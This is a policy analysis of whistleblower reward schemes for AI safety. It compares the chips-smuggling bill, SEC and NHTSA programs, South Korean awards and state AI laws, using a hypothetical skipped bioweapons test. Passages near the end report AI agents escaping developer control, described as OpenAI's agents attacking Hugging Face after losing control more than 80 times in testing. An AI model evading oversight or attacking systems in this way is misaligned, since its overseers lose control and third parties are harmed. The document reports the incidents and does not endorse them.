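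The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (S. 1473) passed the U.S. Senate unanimously in May 2026. Its sponsors modeled it on the SEC's whistleblower program, but it differs in some ways that matter to anyone planning to copy the bill.

| | SEC program | Chips bill, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest case that can earn a reward | Sanctions of more than $1 million | No minimum |
| Whether the agency must pay | Yes, if the whistleblower meets the conditions | The commerce secretary "may" pay |
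| Size of the reward | 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions collected | 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected |
| What decides the exact amount | Significance of the information, help given, deterrence | Accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness |

The most important difference is that the chips bill would leave payment to the secretary's discretion, whereas an SEC whistleblower who meets the conditions has a right to an award and can challenge a refusal in court. That discretion makes the reward worth less to someone deciding whether to risk reporting a smuggling network.

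Whistleblowers would not have to be employees or US citizens, which is useful because much of the smuggling takes place abroad. A bookkeeper at an overseas shipping company could qualify, for example. People who report together would split the reward equally. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and anyone on three government lists of people and organizations subject to sanctions or export restrictions. Informants could file anonymously, through a lawyer if they wished, but might have to identify themselves to collect the reward. They would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and the secretary could bar anyone who repeatedly sent in reports that were not credible.

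Under the bill, some insiders normally could not collect a reward, including officers who handle internal reports of lawbreaking and employees of firms that do compliance work or internal audits for the company. They could collect one if they had told a supervisor or a senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that disclosure was necessary to prevent significant financial harm.

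The last exception suits securities fraud better than smuggling, because a shipment of chips to a military laboratory might cause no financial harm to anyone. The bill also appears to contain a drafting error. It puts the ban on information obtained through a crime in the same clause as the limits on compliance staff, and the exceptions apply to the whole clause. Read literally, someone who stole documents could collect a reward after telling the company and waiting 120 days. An AI safety law that borrowed this text should separate the two rules and make the last exception refer to danger to the public.

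The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would pay rewards from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The money would come from fines in cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information. The fund would first pay whistleblowers and the cost of reviewing and investigating tips and training staff. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could also support export enforcement more generally. The Bureau of Industry and Security would cover the costs from its own budget until the first fines arrived.

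At the end of each year, whatever remained in the fund would go to the Treasury. Under the original text, this could have emptied the fund while whistleblowers were still waiting for their awards. The version the Senate passed would hold back the estimated amount the government still owes them. The Senate also loosened the deadlines. The secretary would still have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation, but would no longer have to finish most investigations within 180 days. Whistleblowers would receive updates every 90 days instead of every 30.

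The rewards could be large. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If BIS collected a $50 million fine from one of them, the informant could receive $5 million to $15 million. But a shell company abroad may never pay its fine, which would leave the informant with little or nothing.

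The Senate text is also unclear about seized goods. Its description of the program covers information that leads to a fine or forfeiture of property, but its award clause mentions only fines. If a tip led the government to seize a container of chips and nobody paid a fine, the informant might get nothing. The U.S. House's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* covers forfeitures that bring net proceeds into the fund.

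A House committee approved a version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version on May 20, and the last action on it as of June was on May 21, according to another tracker, Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June, Representative Thomas Kean filed the program as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides what amendments reach the House floor. Like S. 1792, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

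An engineer who reported the skipped test would gain nothing from this bill, because skipping the test breaks no export rule. But the bill shows that lawmakers from both parties will support paying for information about AI when Congress has already made the conduct illegal and set fines for it, and when the facts are relatively easy to check. Investigators can trace a chip through invoices, shipping records and serial numbers. The skipped test is also documented, but no federal rule prohibits skipping it.

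### Advocates who ask only for protection

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy campaign group, endorsed the chips bill and its financial awards, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The organizations that focus on staff at frontier developers have not proposed similar awards for AI safety reports.

The clearest statement of what they want is *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a best-practice guide that two of Sayidali's co-authors, Ganz and Koch, wrote for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The guide covers seven areas, from who should be protected to how quickly an agency should respond, but it neither recommends rewards nor argues against them. Koch, who founded AIWI, also commented on Beri and Baker's paper, so he knew about the idea of rewards.

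They want the law to state that workers who suffer retaliation can recover lost equity, because equity makes up so much of the pay at frontier developers. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer with that pay would receive roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity, which existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly mention. They also want temporary legal residence for foreign workers who would otherwise lose their visas along with their jobs.

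Ganz and Koch also propose fining companies that retaliate a proportion of their revenue, with the money ideally going to the person harmed, as in California. This could be worth more than many rewards. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 0.1 percent would be $5 million. But an insider whose report prevented a disaster would receive nothing unless the company retaliated.

Their reasoning is partly relevant to rewards, which they do not discuss. They write that the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that no action will follow, so they want agencies to have technical AI expertise and firm deadlines. They cite EU law, which requires an acknowledgment within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. In Beri and Baker's sample, doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation. A reward funded by sanctions does little for someone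 with this doubt, because it pays only if the agency investigates and wins. A capable agency would probably have to come before rewards, or at least at the same time.

Other publications from the same group also leave out rewards. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) suggest five categories of amendments to S. 1792, covering what people can report, who is protected, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. Wilson and colleagues asked for legal protection in 2025. Ganz and Koch helped write all of these publications, so the absence of rewards reflects the priorities of a small circle, not a consensus among many independent experts.

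*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), mentions rewards only once, as something that a few federal laws provide. It discusses whether lawmakers should create a reporting process, how broad the protection should be, and whether to stop companies from using contracts to override it. LawAI presents whistleblower protection as a "low-cost, innovation-friendly" way for the government to gather information, and lists the light burden on industry among its merits. This may explain why the guide says so little about rewards. A reward program would be harder to describe that way, because it would need an office to judge claims and, if sanctions paid for it, fines large enough to worry the companies.

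The burden on industry is a better explanation than cost for leaving rewards out of AI safety bills. The Senate passed the chips bill without a dissenting vote, and Rounds' office stresses that the program needs no new funding because fines would pay for it. But a reward for AI safety whistleblowers would have to come with new rules and fines for developers, which are much more contentious than a ban on retaliation.

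Sayidali and colleagues mention SEC rewards in their list of gaps in the current bills. Outside researchers whom the developer does not pay do much of the testing of AI models, and the bills would not protect them. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years, and they use the comparison to argue that unpaid testers should have the same protection as staff. They do not call for rewards for these testers.

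## Choosing what conduct earns a reward

Whether a new law would reward an engineer for reporting the skipped test depends on what conduct qualifies for a reward. Comparing the options requires a more detailed version of the case.

Suppose a large California developer is preparing to release a new general-purpose model. Its evaluators have planned a three-week test of whether the model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. Ten days before the launch, managers cancel the test to stay on schedule, and an engineer on the safety team reads the messages canceling it. The company has told investors nothing about its testing and has no federal customers, so none of the existing reward programs applies.

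In the first version of the case, the company has promised in its published safety framework to run this test before every major release. In the second, the framework doesn't mention the test, and the company is free to release the model without it. If the model could help with a weapon, releasing it would be lawful but dangerous conduct, meaning it would create a serious risk to the public without breaking any rule.

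| What triggers the reward | Test promised, then skipped | Test never promised |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of law | Pays, if the law makes the promise binding | Pays nothing |
| A breach of the developer's own framework | Pays | Pays nothing |
| A substantial and specific danger | Pays only if the engineer has other evidence that the model is dangerous | Pays only if the engineer has other evidence that the model is dangerous |

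### Paying for violations of law

California's SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities, how it assesses whether a model has them, and how it weighs the results before release. The company decides which tests to promise, but skipping a promised test is a violation, for which the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

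To win a case over the first version, the attorney general would have to prove that the framework promised the test and that the company released the model without running it. Internal records should show whether the test took place, but whether the company promised it depends on the framework's wording. "We will test every major model for biological weapons risk before release" leaves much less room for dispute than "we will carry out appropriate evaluations." The company may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full text for five years. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework.

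The company could commit a second violation by hiding the first. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If that summary falsely claims full compliance, the engineer has information that no outsider could get. If it lists only the tests the company ran, anyone can find the missing ones by comparing it with the framework. A program that pays only for original information would then owe the engineer little or nothing.

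These duties concern only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

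A test for biological weapons risk fits this definition, but a test for help with conventional explosives does not, even if the model could guide a terrorist attack that killed hundreds. LawAI raised the explosives example about an earlier draft, and the final law has the same gap. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, who work at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, call the standard prohibitively high in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), because it leaves out harms such as biased hiring and damage to children's mental health. This is a strong objection to a law that decides whom a company may fire, but a weaker one to a reward program. A higher bar makes more sense for rewards because someone has to judge every claim and find the money to pay them.

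The figures are also less precise than they look. Nobody can count the victims of an attack that has not happened, so the two sides would argue about whether the risk was foreseeable and material. The company could rely on an exception for information already public in a similar form. It might claim that the model only repeats what textbooks contain, and the canceled test was the best way to check this.

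Rewarding only reports of violations also gives people a reason to wait. When the managers cancel the test, the company has not yet broken its promise, because it could still postpone the launch and run the test. If the engineer reports the cancellation that day and state officials persuade the company to run the test before launching, there is no violation and no reward. An engineer who waits until after the launch has a violation to report and could earn the reward. To avoid rewarding delay, a reward law should cover violations that are about to happen and pay for reports that prevent them.

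The company might also escape by changing its framework. SB 53 lets a developer do this if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the managers deleted the promise on the day they canceled the test, the public might not learn of the change until 20 days after the launch.

A federal reward law would have to mention state violations explicitly to cover them. S. 1792 protects people who report violations of federal law, which does not include California's SB 53. Gitau and colleagues warn that this leaves out a researcher who reports a breach of its framework rules, and they want the bill to cover state AI laws too. A reward law with the same wording would pay nothing for reporting a violation in either version of the skipped test.

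### Paying for broken promises

A reward law could pay for reports of any breach of a developer's published framework, whether or not the breach is illegal. This would cover some conduct that SB 53 leaves out. SB 53 does not require a developer with $300 million in revenue to follow a framework, and a large developer may promise to test for harms too small to count as catastrophic.

The drawback is that companies may promise less. The 2025 *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, from a group advising the state's governor, seemed to support protecting people who report lawful risks only if the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) responded that such a limit would discourage companies from adopting strong policies and might lead to riskier conduct overall. A reward would probably strengthen this effect because, as with securities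 claims, vague promises leave employees less to report. In the second version of the skipped test, the company faces no claim because it promised nothing.

SB 53 only partly solves this problem. A large developer must have a framework and publicly justify material changes to it, but it can write a vague one from the start. If a law required certain tests of every large developer, a vague framework would no longer be an advantage. A reward for violations would then cover both versions of the case, and lawmakers would not need a separate reward for reporting broken promises.

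### Paying for danger

Many laws already protect people who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. Besides the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees, Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois law that uses nearly the same words for workers who report in good faith, and a federal railroad law that protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions. All three protect whistleblowers from retaliation but do not reward them.

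The pending U.S. Senate bill, S. 1792, adds a condition to this standard. It would protect people who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a fired worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might take years to settle what it means, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

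The burden is somewhat lighter than this suggests, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that the conduct fits its definition. A worker who turned out to be wrong about the company's response could still be protected. But Gitau and colleagues are right that the extra words make protection less certain. An engineer deciding whether to speak up should not have to predict how a court will judge the managers' response.

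A condition about how the developer handled a danger is more useful for rewards than for whistleblower protection. Developers employ safety teams to look for dangerous abilities, and a good team will sometimes find them. Suppose a company discovers on Monday that its model can help with a weapon, and by Friday it has postponed the launch and started work on a fix. Its safety process has worked, but if a reward depended only on the existence of a danger, an employee who sent Monday's test result to the government could collect one. Lawmakers could therefore apply the condition only to rewards and define it, for example by requiring that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead without safeguards that the regulator considers adequate.

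The danger standard does not suit the skipped test well. The engineer knows that nobody ran the test but does not know what it would have found, and the model may be harmless. To show a specific danger in either version, the engineer would need more, such as evidence that the previous model came close to the company's danger threshold and that the new one is much better at biology.

A standard based on danger works better when the company has tested its model. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own testing shows that, with a little manipulation, the model would give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An insider there could hand over the test result as proof. But staff at a company that never tests its models have much less to report, which gives companies a reason not to test. A scheme that rewards reports of danger therefore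 also needs to reward reports that a company skipped required tests.

### Whether to pay when the conduct is lawful

Governments often write safety rules after something has gone wrong, and the first disaster involving AI could be very large. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. It also told a state department to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year. Until the rules catch up, the law may not cover some of the most serious dangers, and a reward only for reporting violations would not encourage anyone to report them.

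A reward for reporting that a company broke its own safety commitments can favor the less important report. Suppose an engineer reports that a company skipped a promised test, and the model later turns out to be harmless. An evaluator at another company reports that a model gave real help with a weapon in testing and that managers released it anyway, which the company's vague safety framework allowed. The engineer could earn a reward and the evaluator could not, even though both risked their jobs and equity and the evaluator's report matters far more to the public.

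The main objection is that there is no agreed test of danger. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI and that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. A securities regulator can compare a company's accounts with its bank records, but an AI regulator that receives a worrying test score has no agreed threshold for deciding whether it indicates danger.

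Rewarding reports of lawful conduct could also be unfair to companies. If the reward is a share of a sanction, the government has to fine a company for something no rule prohibited. This objection is much weaker if the reward comes from public funds, because the company would pay no fine. It might still face an investigation and bad publicity over a decision that was legal when it was made.

Some claims would also be policy disagreements. Jacob Coxon's warning about AI, for example, did not allege any safety failure at Anthropic. If a general belief that AI is dangerous could earn a reward, much of the staff at frontier developers might have a claim. The word "specific" in the danger standard should rule out a warning like Coxon's. It is less helpful when an engineer thinks a model needs four weeks of testing and the head of the safety team thinks two are enough.

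Trade secret law adds a risk for the insider. LawAI explains that since 2016 federal law has protected people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer has that protection in the first version of the skipped test, but in the second version could be liable for sending the same internal messages to the same official. A law that rewarded reports of lawful conduct would have to extend the immunity to those reports, or it would encourage people to take a legal risk they might not know about.

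### South Korea's public-interest awards

South Korea comes closest to rewarding whistleblowers simply for reporting a danger. Its Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission lets insiders claim a share of the money their reports bring in for public bodies, up to 30 percent according to *Anti-Corruption 2026* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Since 2016 the commission has also been able to give awards to people whose reports served the public interest, even if the government collected nothing.

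The commission's legal commentary, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), lists the possible grounds for an award. The commission can pay when the offender received a criminal sentence, even a suspended one, or when an authority ordered the offender to correct the problem. It can also pay when a report contributed to a change in the law that will prevent such violations, or helped to prevent a disaster or stop it from spreading. The commentary gives the example of a report that led to the reinforcement of a badly built structure and so prevented greater harm.

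The commission raised the maximum award from 200 million to 500 million won in December 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Public Interest Whistleblower Rewards Increased to Up to 500 Million KRW*. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Republic of Korea whistle blower reward programme* puts the old limit at $152,000, which makes the new one about $380,000 at the same exchange rate.

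South Korea does not make the reward depend on a fine, but the whistleblower must still report a violation. The *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011) covers only acts that are punishable under a listed law by a criminal penalty or an administrative measure, such as the loss of a license. The Asia Business Daily gives the number of listed laws as 471.

The Act covers violations that are likely to happen, which would solve the timing problem in the skipped test. Suppose SB 53 were on the Korean list. In the first version, the engineer could report ten days before the launch and, if an authority then ordered the company to run the test, could receive an award even though nobody had paid a fine. In the second version, the engineer would receive nothing.

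One weakness of the awards as an incentive is that an insider deciding whether to risk a career cannot count on the money, even if the report succeeds. The commission chooses the recipients itself or on another agency's recommendation, and whistleblowers have no right to apply.

### Protecting widely and paying narrowly

One compromise is to protect everyone who reports a serious danger but pay only for reports of violations. California's SB 53 already provides part of the protection. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's AI provisions, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. California could add a reward for reporting violations. This approach would be simple to run, and no company would face a penalty for conduct that no rule forbade.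 But an insider who reported an alarming test result that managers had lawfully ignored would still earn nothing.

Alternatively, the government could pay for reports of lawful but dangerous conduct only when an agency acts on them. The engineer would earn a reward if a regulator checked the claim and then ordered the company to run the test, delay the release or strengthen its safeguards. Such an order would direct the company's future conduct rather than punish its past conduct, so it would avoid the problem of fair notice. Requiring an order would also screen out most policy disagreements, because a regulator cannot base an order on a general fear of AI.

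The regulator would still have to judge whether the danger was real, but if it had access to the model, it could often check by running the missing test itself. Bug bounties already pay people for finding hazards in lawful products, and they work partly because the company can similarly reproduce the flaw.

However, the agency must have the power to act, and SB 53 does not let officials order a test or delay a release. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations and can pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. In the second version, the most the engineer could realistically hope for might be a change in the law, which could take years.

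The insider would also depend on officials who may be slow, understaffed or reluctant to confront a powerful company. Doubt that anyone will act already deters whistleblowers, and this rule would make the reward uncertain for the same reason. A law could reduce this uncertainty by listing the official actions that earn a reward, as the Korean rules do, and by letting insiders apply for one and appeal a refusal. It should also pay for the action rather than the test result. If the regulator orders the test and the model proves harmless, the engineer still gave the regulator a good reason to check.

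The two compromises can work together. Protection would cover anyone who reasonably believes there is a serious danger, whatever the company has done about it. Payment would cover violations, including those a report prevented, as well as lawful dangers that the developer failed to address and an agency then acted on. Lawmakers could start by paying only for violations and add lawful dangers once an agency has the power and technical staff to act on them.

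### Who can claim

Choosing the right conduct to reward does little good if the people who know about it cannot claim the reward. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Reward laws tend to exclude people with similar jobs, as the chips bill does with most compliance staff. If a state copied SB 53's definition and also barred safety staff from rewards, the safety team would be protected but unable to collect a reward, while other employees could collect one without the same protection. California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees, but only when they report a violation of law. In the second version, an engineer in the sales department who heard about the canceled test would have no protection under either statute.

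Safety researchers should be eligible, because their employer pays them to find hazards and report them inside the company, not to go to the government when managers ignore the findings. Under a useful South Korean rule, the commission may reduce or refuse payment to people with a legal duty to report the violation to the authorities, and to officials who report matters within their own work. A researcher at an AI developer normally has no such duty. But a researcher who hides a dangerous result from managers in order to report it later for money should lose the reward.

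The same rule suits auditors. If the law requires an auditor to tell the regulator about violations, reporting is already part of the job and does not need a reward. If the auditor answers only to the developer that hired it, a reward may be its only financial reason to speak up. An auditor who knowingly certified that the company had followed its framework should not profit from later reporting that the company had not.

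Most current laws and bills define insiders too narrowly for outside evaluators, because those who test models through unpaid partnerships may be neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a nonpublic AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. LawAI praised an early draft of California's SB 53 for including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but contractors were later removed from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

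South Korea's definition of an insider is a good model for AI. It covers employees and interns, people who work for the company under a contract, staff of organizations under the company's influence, and people the company supervises or instructs. Most outside evaluators would probably fit one of these groups. A reward law could add the access test that Gitau and colleagues propose, to make sure unpaid evaluators qualify.

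South Korea has also paid complete outsiders. It originally let anyone claim a share of the money that a report brought in, and professional informants began to report minor offenses by small businesses in large numbers. Some created the offense themselves, according to the commission, by persuading unqualified pharmacy assistants to sell medicine, filming them, and reporting the pharmacy. The commission limited each person to ten payments a year from late 2014, and in 2016 the law restricted this kind of payment to insiders. The Constitutional Court upheld the restriction in 2021, reasoning that outsiders' reports tend to be less accurate and that outsiders face less risk of retaliation.

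An AI program would lose little by adopting a similar restriction. Outsiders are unlikely to learn about a canceled test unless they compare the company's published documents, and they can point out any discrepancy they find in public without risking their jobs. Outsiders who find dangerous flaws in a released model can report them through bug bounties.

People who took part in the conduct are the hardest group to deal with, because they often know the most. The Justice Department's corporate awards exclude them. South Korea's 2011 Act is more flexible. It allows a lighter punishment, or none, for whistleblowers whose reports expose their own crimes, and the commission may refuse payment to insiders who planned the violation or played a leading part in it.

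The Korean approach would work better for the skipped test than a strict ban, which would let the company disqualify many of the witnesses by giving each of them a small part in the decision. The manager who canceled the test would get nothing. The evaluator who stopped work on the manager's instructions could claim a reward, and so could an employee who drafted a false compliance statement under orders, perhaps for a smaller amount. In the second version, releasing the model without the test is legal, so the law would have to specifically exclude whoever made that decision.

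## Paying for rewards when fines are small or absent

Sanction-funded rewards depend on large fines, and most of the AI safety laws passed so far set low ones. The table shows the maximum fine under four of these laws and what an insider would receive if a program paid 10 to 30 percent of it, as the SEC does.

| Law | Maximum fine | A 10 to 30 percent share | More than $1 million, as the SEC requires? |
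|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 to $300,000 | Not for a single violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $100,000 to $300,000, then $300,000 to $900,000 | Only for a later violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $150 million to $450 million for a developer with $50 billion in revenue | Yes, but the EU pays no rewards |
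| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $20,000 | About $2,000 to $6,000 | No |

SB 53's penalty clause (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) ties the fine to the severity of the violation and lets only the attorney general sue for it. Suppose California added a reward program on the SEC model, and the developer in the skipped test had promised the test in its safety framework. Even if the state won the maximum fine of $1 million for that broken promise, the engineer would get nothing, because the SEC's rule requires sanctions of more than $1 million. If the company had also published a summary falsely claiming that it had followed its framework, the state could seek up to $2 million for the two violations, and the engineer's share of the full amount would be $200,000 to $600,000. For the engineer to receive the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk at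 OpenAI, the state would have to win the maximum for seven violations in one case and pay the top rate.

Both American laws originally had higher maximum fines. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the cut among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the governor obtained the lower figures in exchange for signing the bill.

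Low fines also fit the purpose of these laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Such a law can produce much of this evidence without large fines, but rewards funded from fines need large fines to be effective.

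The EU can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows, but insiders who report a developer to the European Commission get no share of them or any other reward. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The EU's rules also cover more conduct than SB 53. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so skipping a biological weapons test might break the rules even if the company had never promised to run one. If the EU paid rewards, it would need to cap them, because few governments could defend paying $450 million for one tip.

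In South Korea, a share of the largest fine under the AI Basic Act would not cover an insider's legal bills. But the country also gives public-interest awards that do not depend on fines and can reach 500 million won, more than sixteen times that fine. If an AI violation falls under a law on the official list of covered laws, an insider could therefore receive far more than the company paid. That would break Beri and Baker's rule that a reward must stay below the sanction. The main safeguard against staged violations would be the Korean commission's power to refuse payment to anyone who planned one.

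### Fines so far

None of the four laws appears to have led to a fine by early December 2026. New York's has not taken effect. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. South Korea's Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to fine companies for at least a year.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, has already accused OpenAI of breaking it by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The state said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell below the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical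 safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which an attack on a company's servers will rarely cause.

When the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the first page of the complaint cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53's penalty clause. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

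The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. If it instead counted each customer the company had misled, as California courts have done in other cases, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Even if the state shared such penalties with informants, an employee deciding whether to come forward could not predict the total to within a factor of a thousand.

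An informant could have helped the state. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

### The vehicle-safety program

The closest American precedent for an AI safety reward is in the car industry. In 2015 Congress authorized the Transportation Department to pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships for reports about vehicle safety. The program, run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers defects likely to cause death or serious injury as well as violations of the rules, so an insider can report a defect without showing that anyone broke the law. But the rewards come from fines, with the same percentages and $1 million threshold as at the SEC.

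Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, gave NHTSA evidence in 2016 that the company had failed to deal properly with engines that could seize or catch fire. Hyundai fired him that year. In November 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to settlements nominally worth $210 million, and a year later the agency awarded Kim more than $24 million. This was the first award from the program, which Congress had created nearly six years earlier. NHTSA did not issue the program's final rules until December 2024.

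Kim's award was about 30 percent of $81 million, the part of the settlements that the companies had to pay in cash. They agreed to spend another $56 million on safety improvements, and would owe the remaining $73 million only if they broke the terms. At the same rate, Kim would have received $63 million if the regulator had taken the whole $210 million in cash, and nothing if it had made the companies spend it all on safety.

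An AI regulator would face the same choice. It might reasonably prefer that a developer spend $50 million on better testing rather than pay it to the Treasury, but if rewards were based only on cash collected, the engineer who reported the developer would get no share of that money. A law could avoid this by counting money a settlement requires a company to spend as part of the sanction, and paying the informant's share from another source.

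Many useful reports produce no fine. If an insider reports faulty brakes and the carmaker recalls the cars at once, NHTSA has protected drivers but may have no fine from which to pay a reward. The engineer who reports the canceled test before the launch may also go unpaid. The vehicle-safety law lets insiders report dangers that involve no violation, but in effect they can be paid only if there was one. An AI law that rewarded reports of danger would repeat this mistake if it paid rewards only from fines.

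### Raising the fines

The simplest response to small fines is to make them bigger. Gitau and colleagues call the civil penalties in state laws wholly insufficient as deterrents, given how much money AI companies have. They propose a federal penalty for retaliation against whistleblowers of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation. Lawmakers could use the same formula for safety violations. The next table compares an insider's reward from one maximum fine at two developers, one just large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties and one a hundred times larger.

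| Maximum fine per violation | Reward at a developer with $500 million in revenue | Reward at a developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million to $3 million | $1 million to $3 million |
| 0.1 percent of revenue | $50,000 to $150,000 | $5 million to $15 million |
| 1 percent of revenue | $500,000 to $1.5 million | $50 million to $150 million |

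Basing fines on a percentage of revenue makes sense for deterrence, because a fine that would hurt a small company is trivial to a large one. Basing rewards on revenue makes less sense, because an engineer at a company with a hundred times the revenue may have more equity to lose, but not a hundred times more. Lawmakers could base the fine on revenue, cap the reward in dollars, and save the rest to pay whistleblowers in cases where the fine is too small. They could also copy the EU's rule, which sets the maximum fine at a fixed amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with large investments and little revenue could then still face a serious fine.

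These are maximums, and an insider would usually get less. SB 53 requires the court to consider severity, and a developer that skipped one test and released a harmless model would have a good argument for a small fine. Companies also settle for far less than the maximum. The SEC's median settlement, for example, is $1 million. The bigger the possible fine, the more a developer gains by fighting the case for years while the insider waits for the reward.

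Higher fines would also revive the opposition that weakened SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the weaker version that became law, though Anthropic supported it. Even if higher fines passed, they wouldn't fund a reward for an engineer who prevented a violation or reported a danger that was legal.

### Money from the legislature

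A government can also pay rewards from its ordinary budget. The State Department's Rewards for Justice program has done this since 1984, mainly for information about terrorism and more recently about foreign cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people. A tip that helps prevent an attack can qualify even if nobody pays a fine. That suits AI safety, where the best report is one that stops a dangerous release. The State Department often advertises rewards of up to $10 million, so informants know what they might receive. But the secretary of state has the final say on every award, and informants cannot challenge the decision in court.

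The Justice Department's October 2026 program for healthcare offenses and government fraud also separates the reward from the fine. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, and the informant can still qualify for a larger reward if the case ends in large penalties or forfeitures (Justice Department, 2026). The smaller reward does not require the case to bring in much money (Justice Department, *Whistleblower Rewards Program*, 2026). The department can pay it at about the time prosecutors file the charges, without waiting for a conviction (EconoTimes, *Trump's Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules*, 2026).

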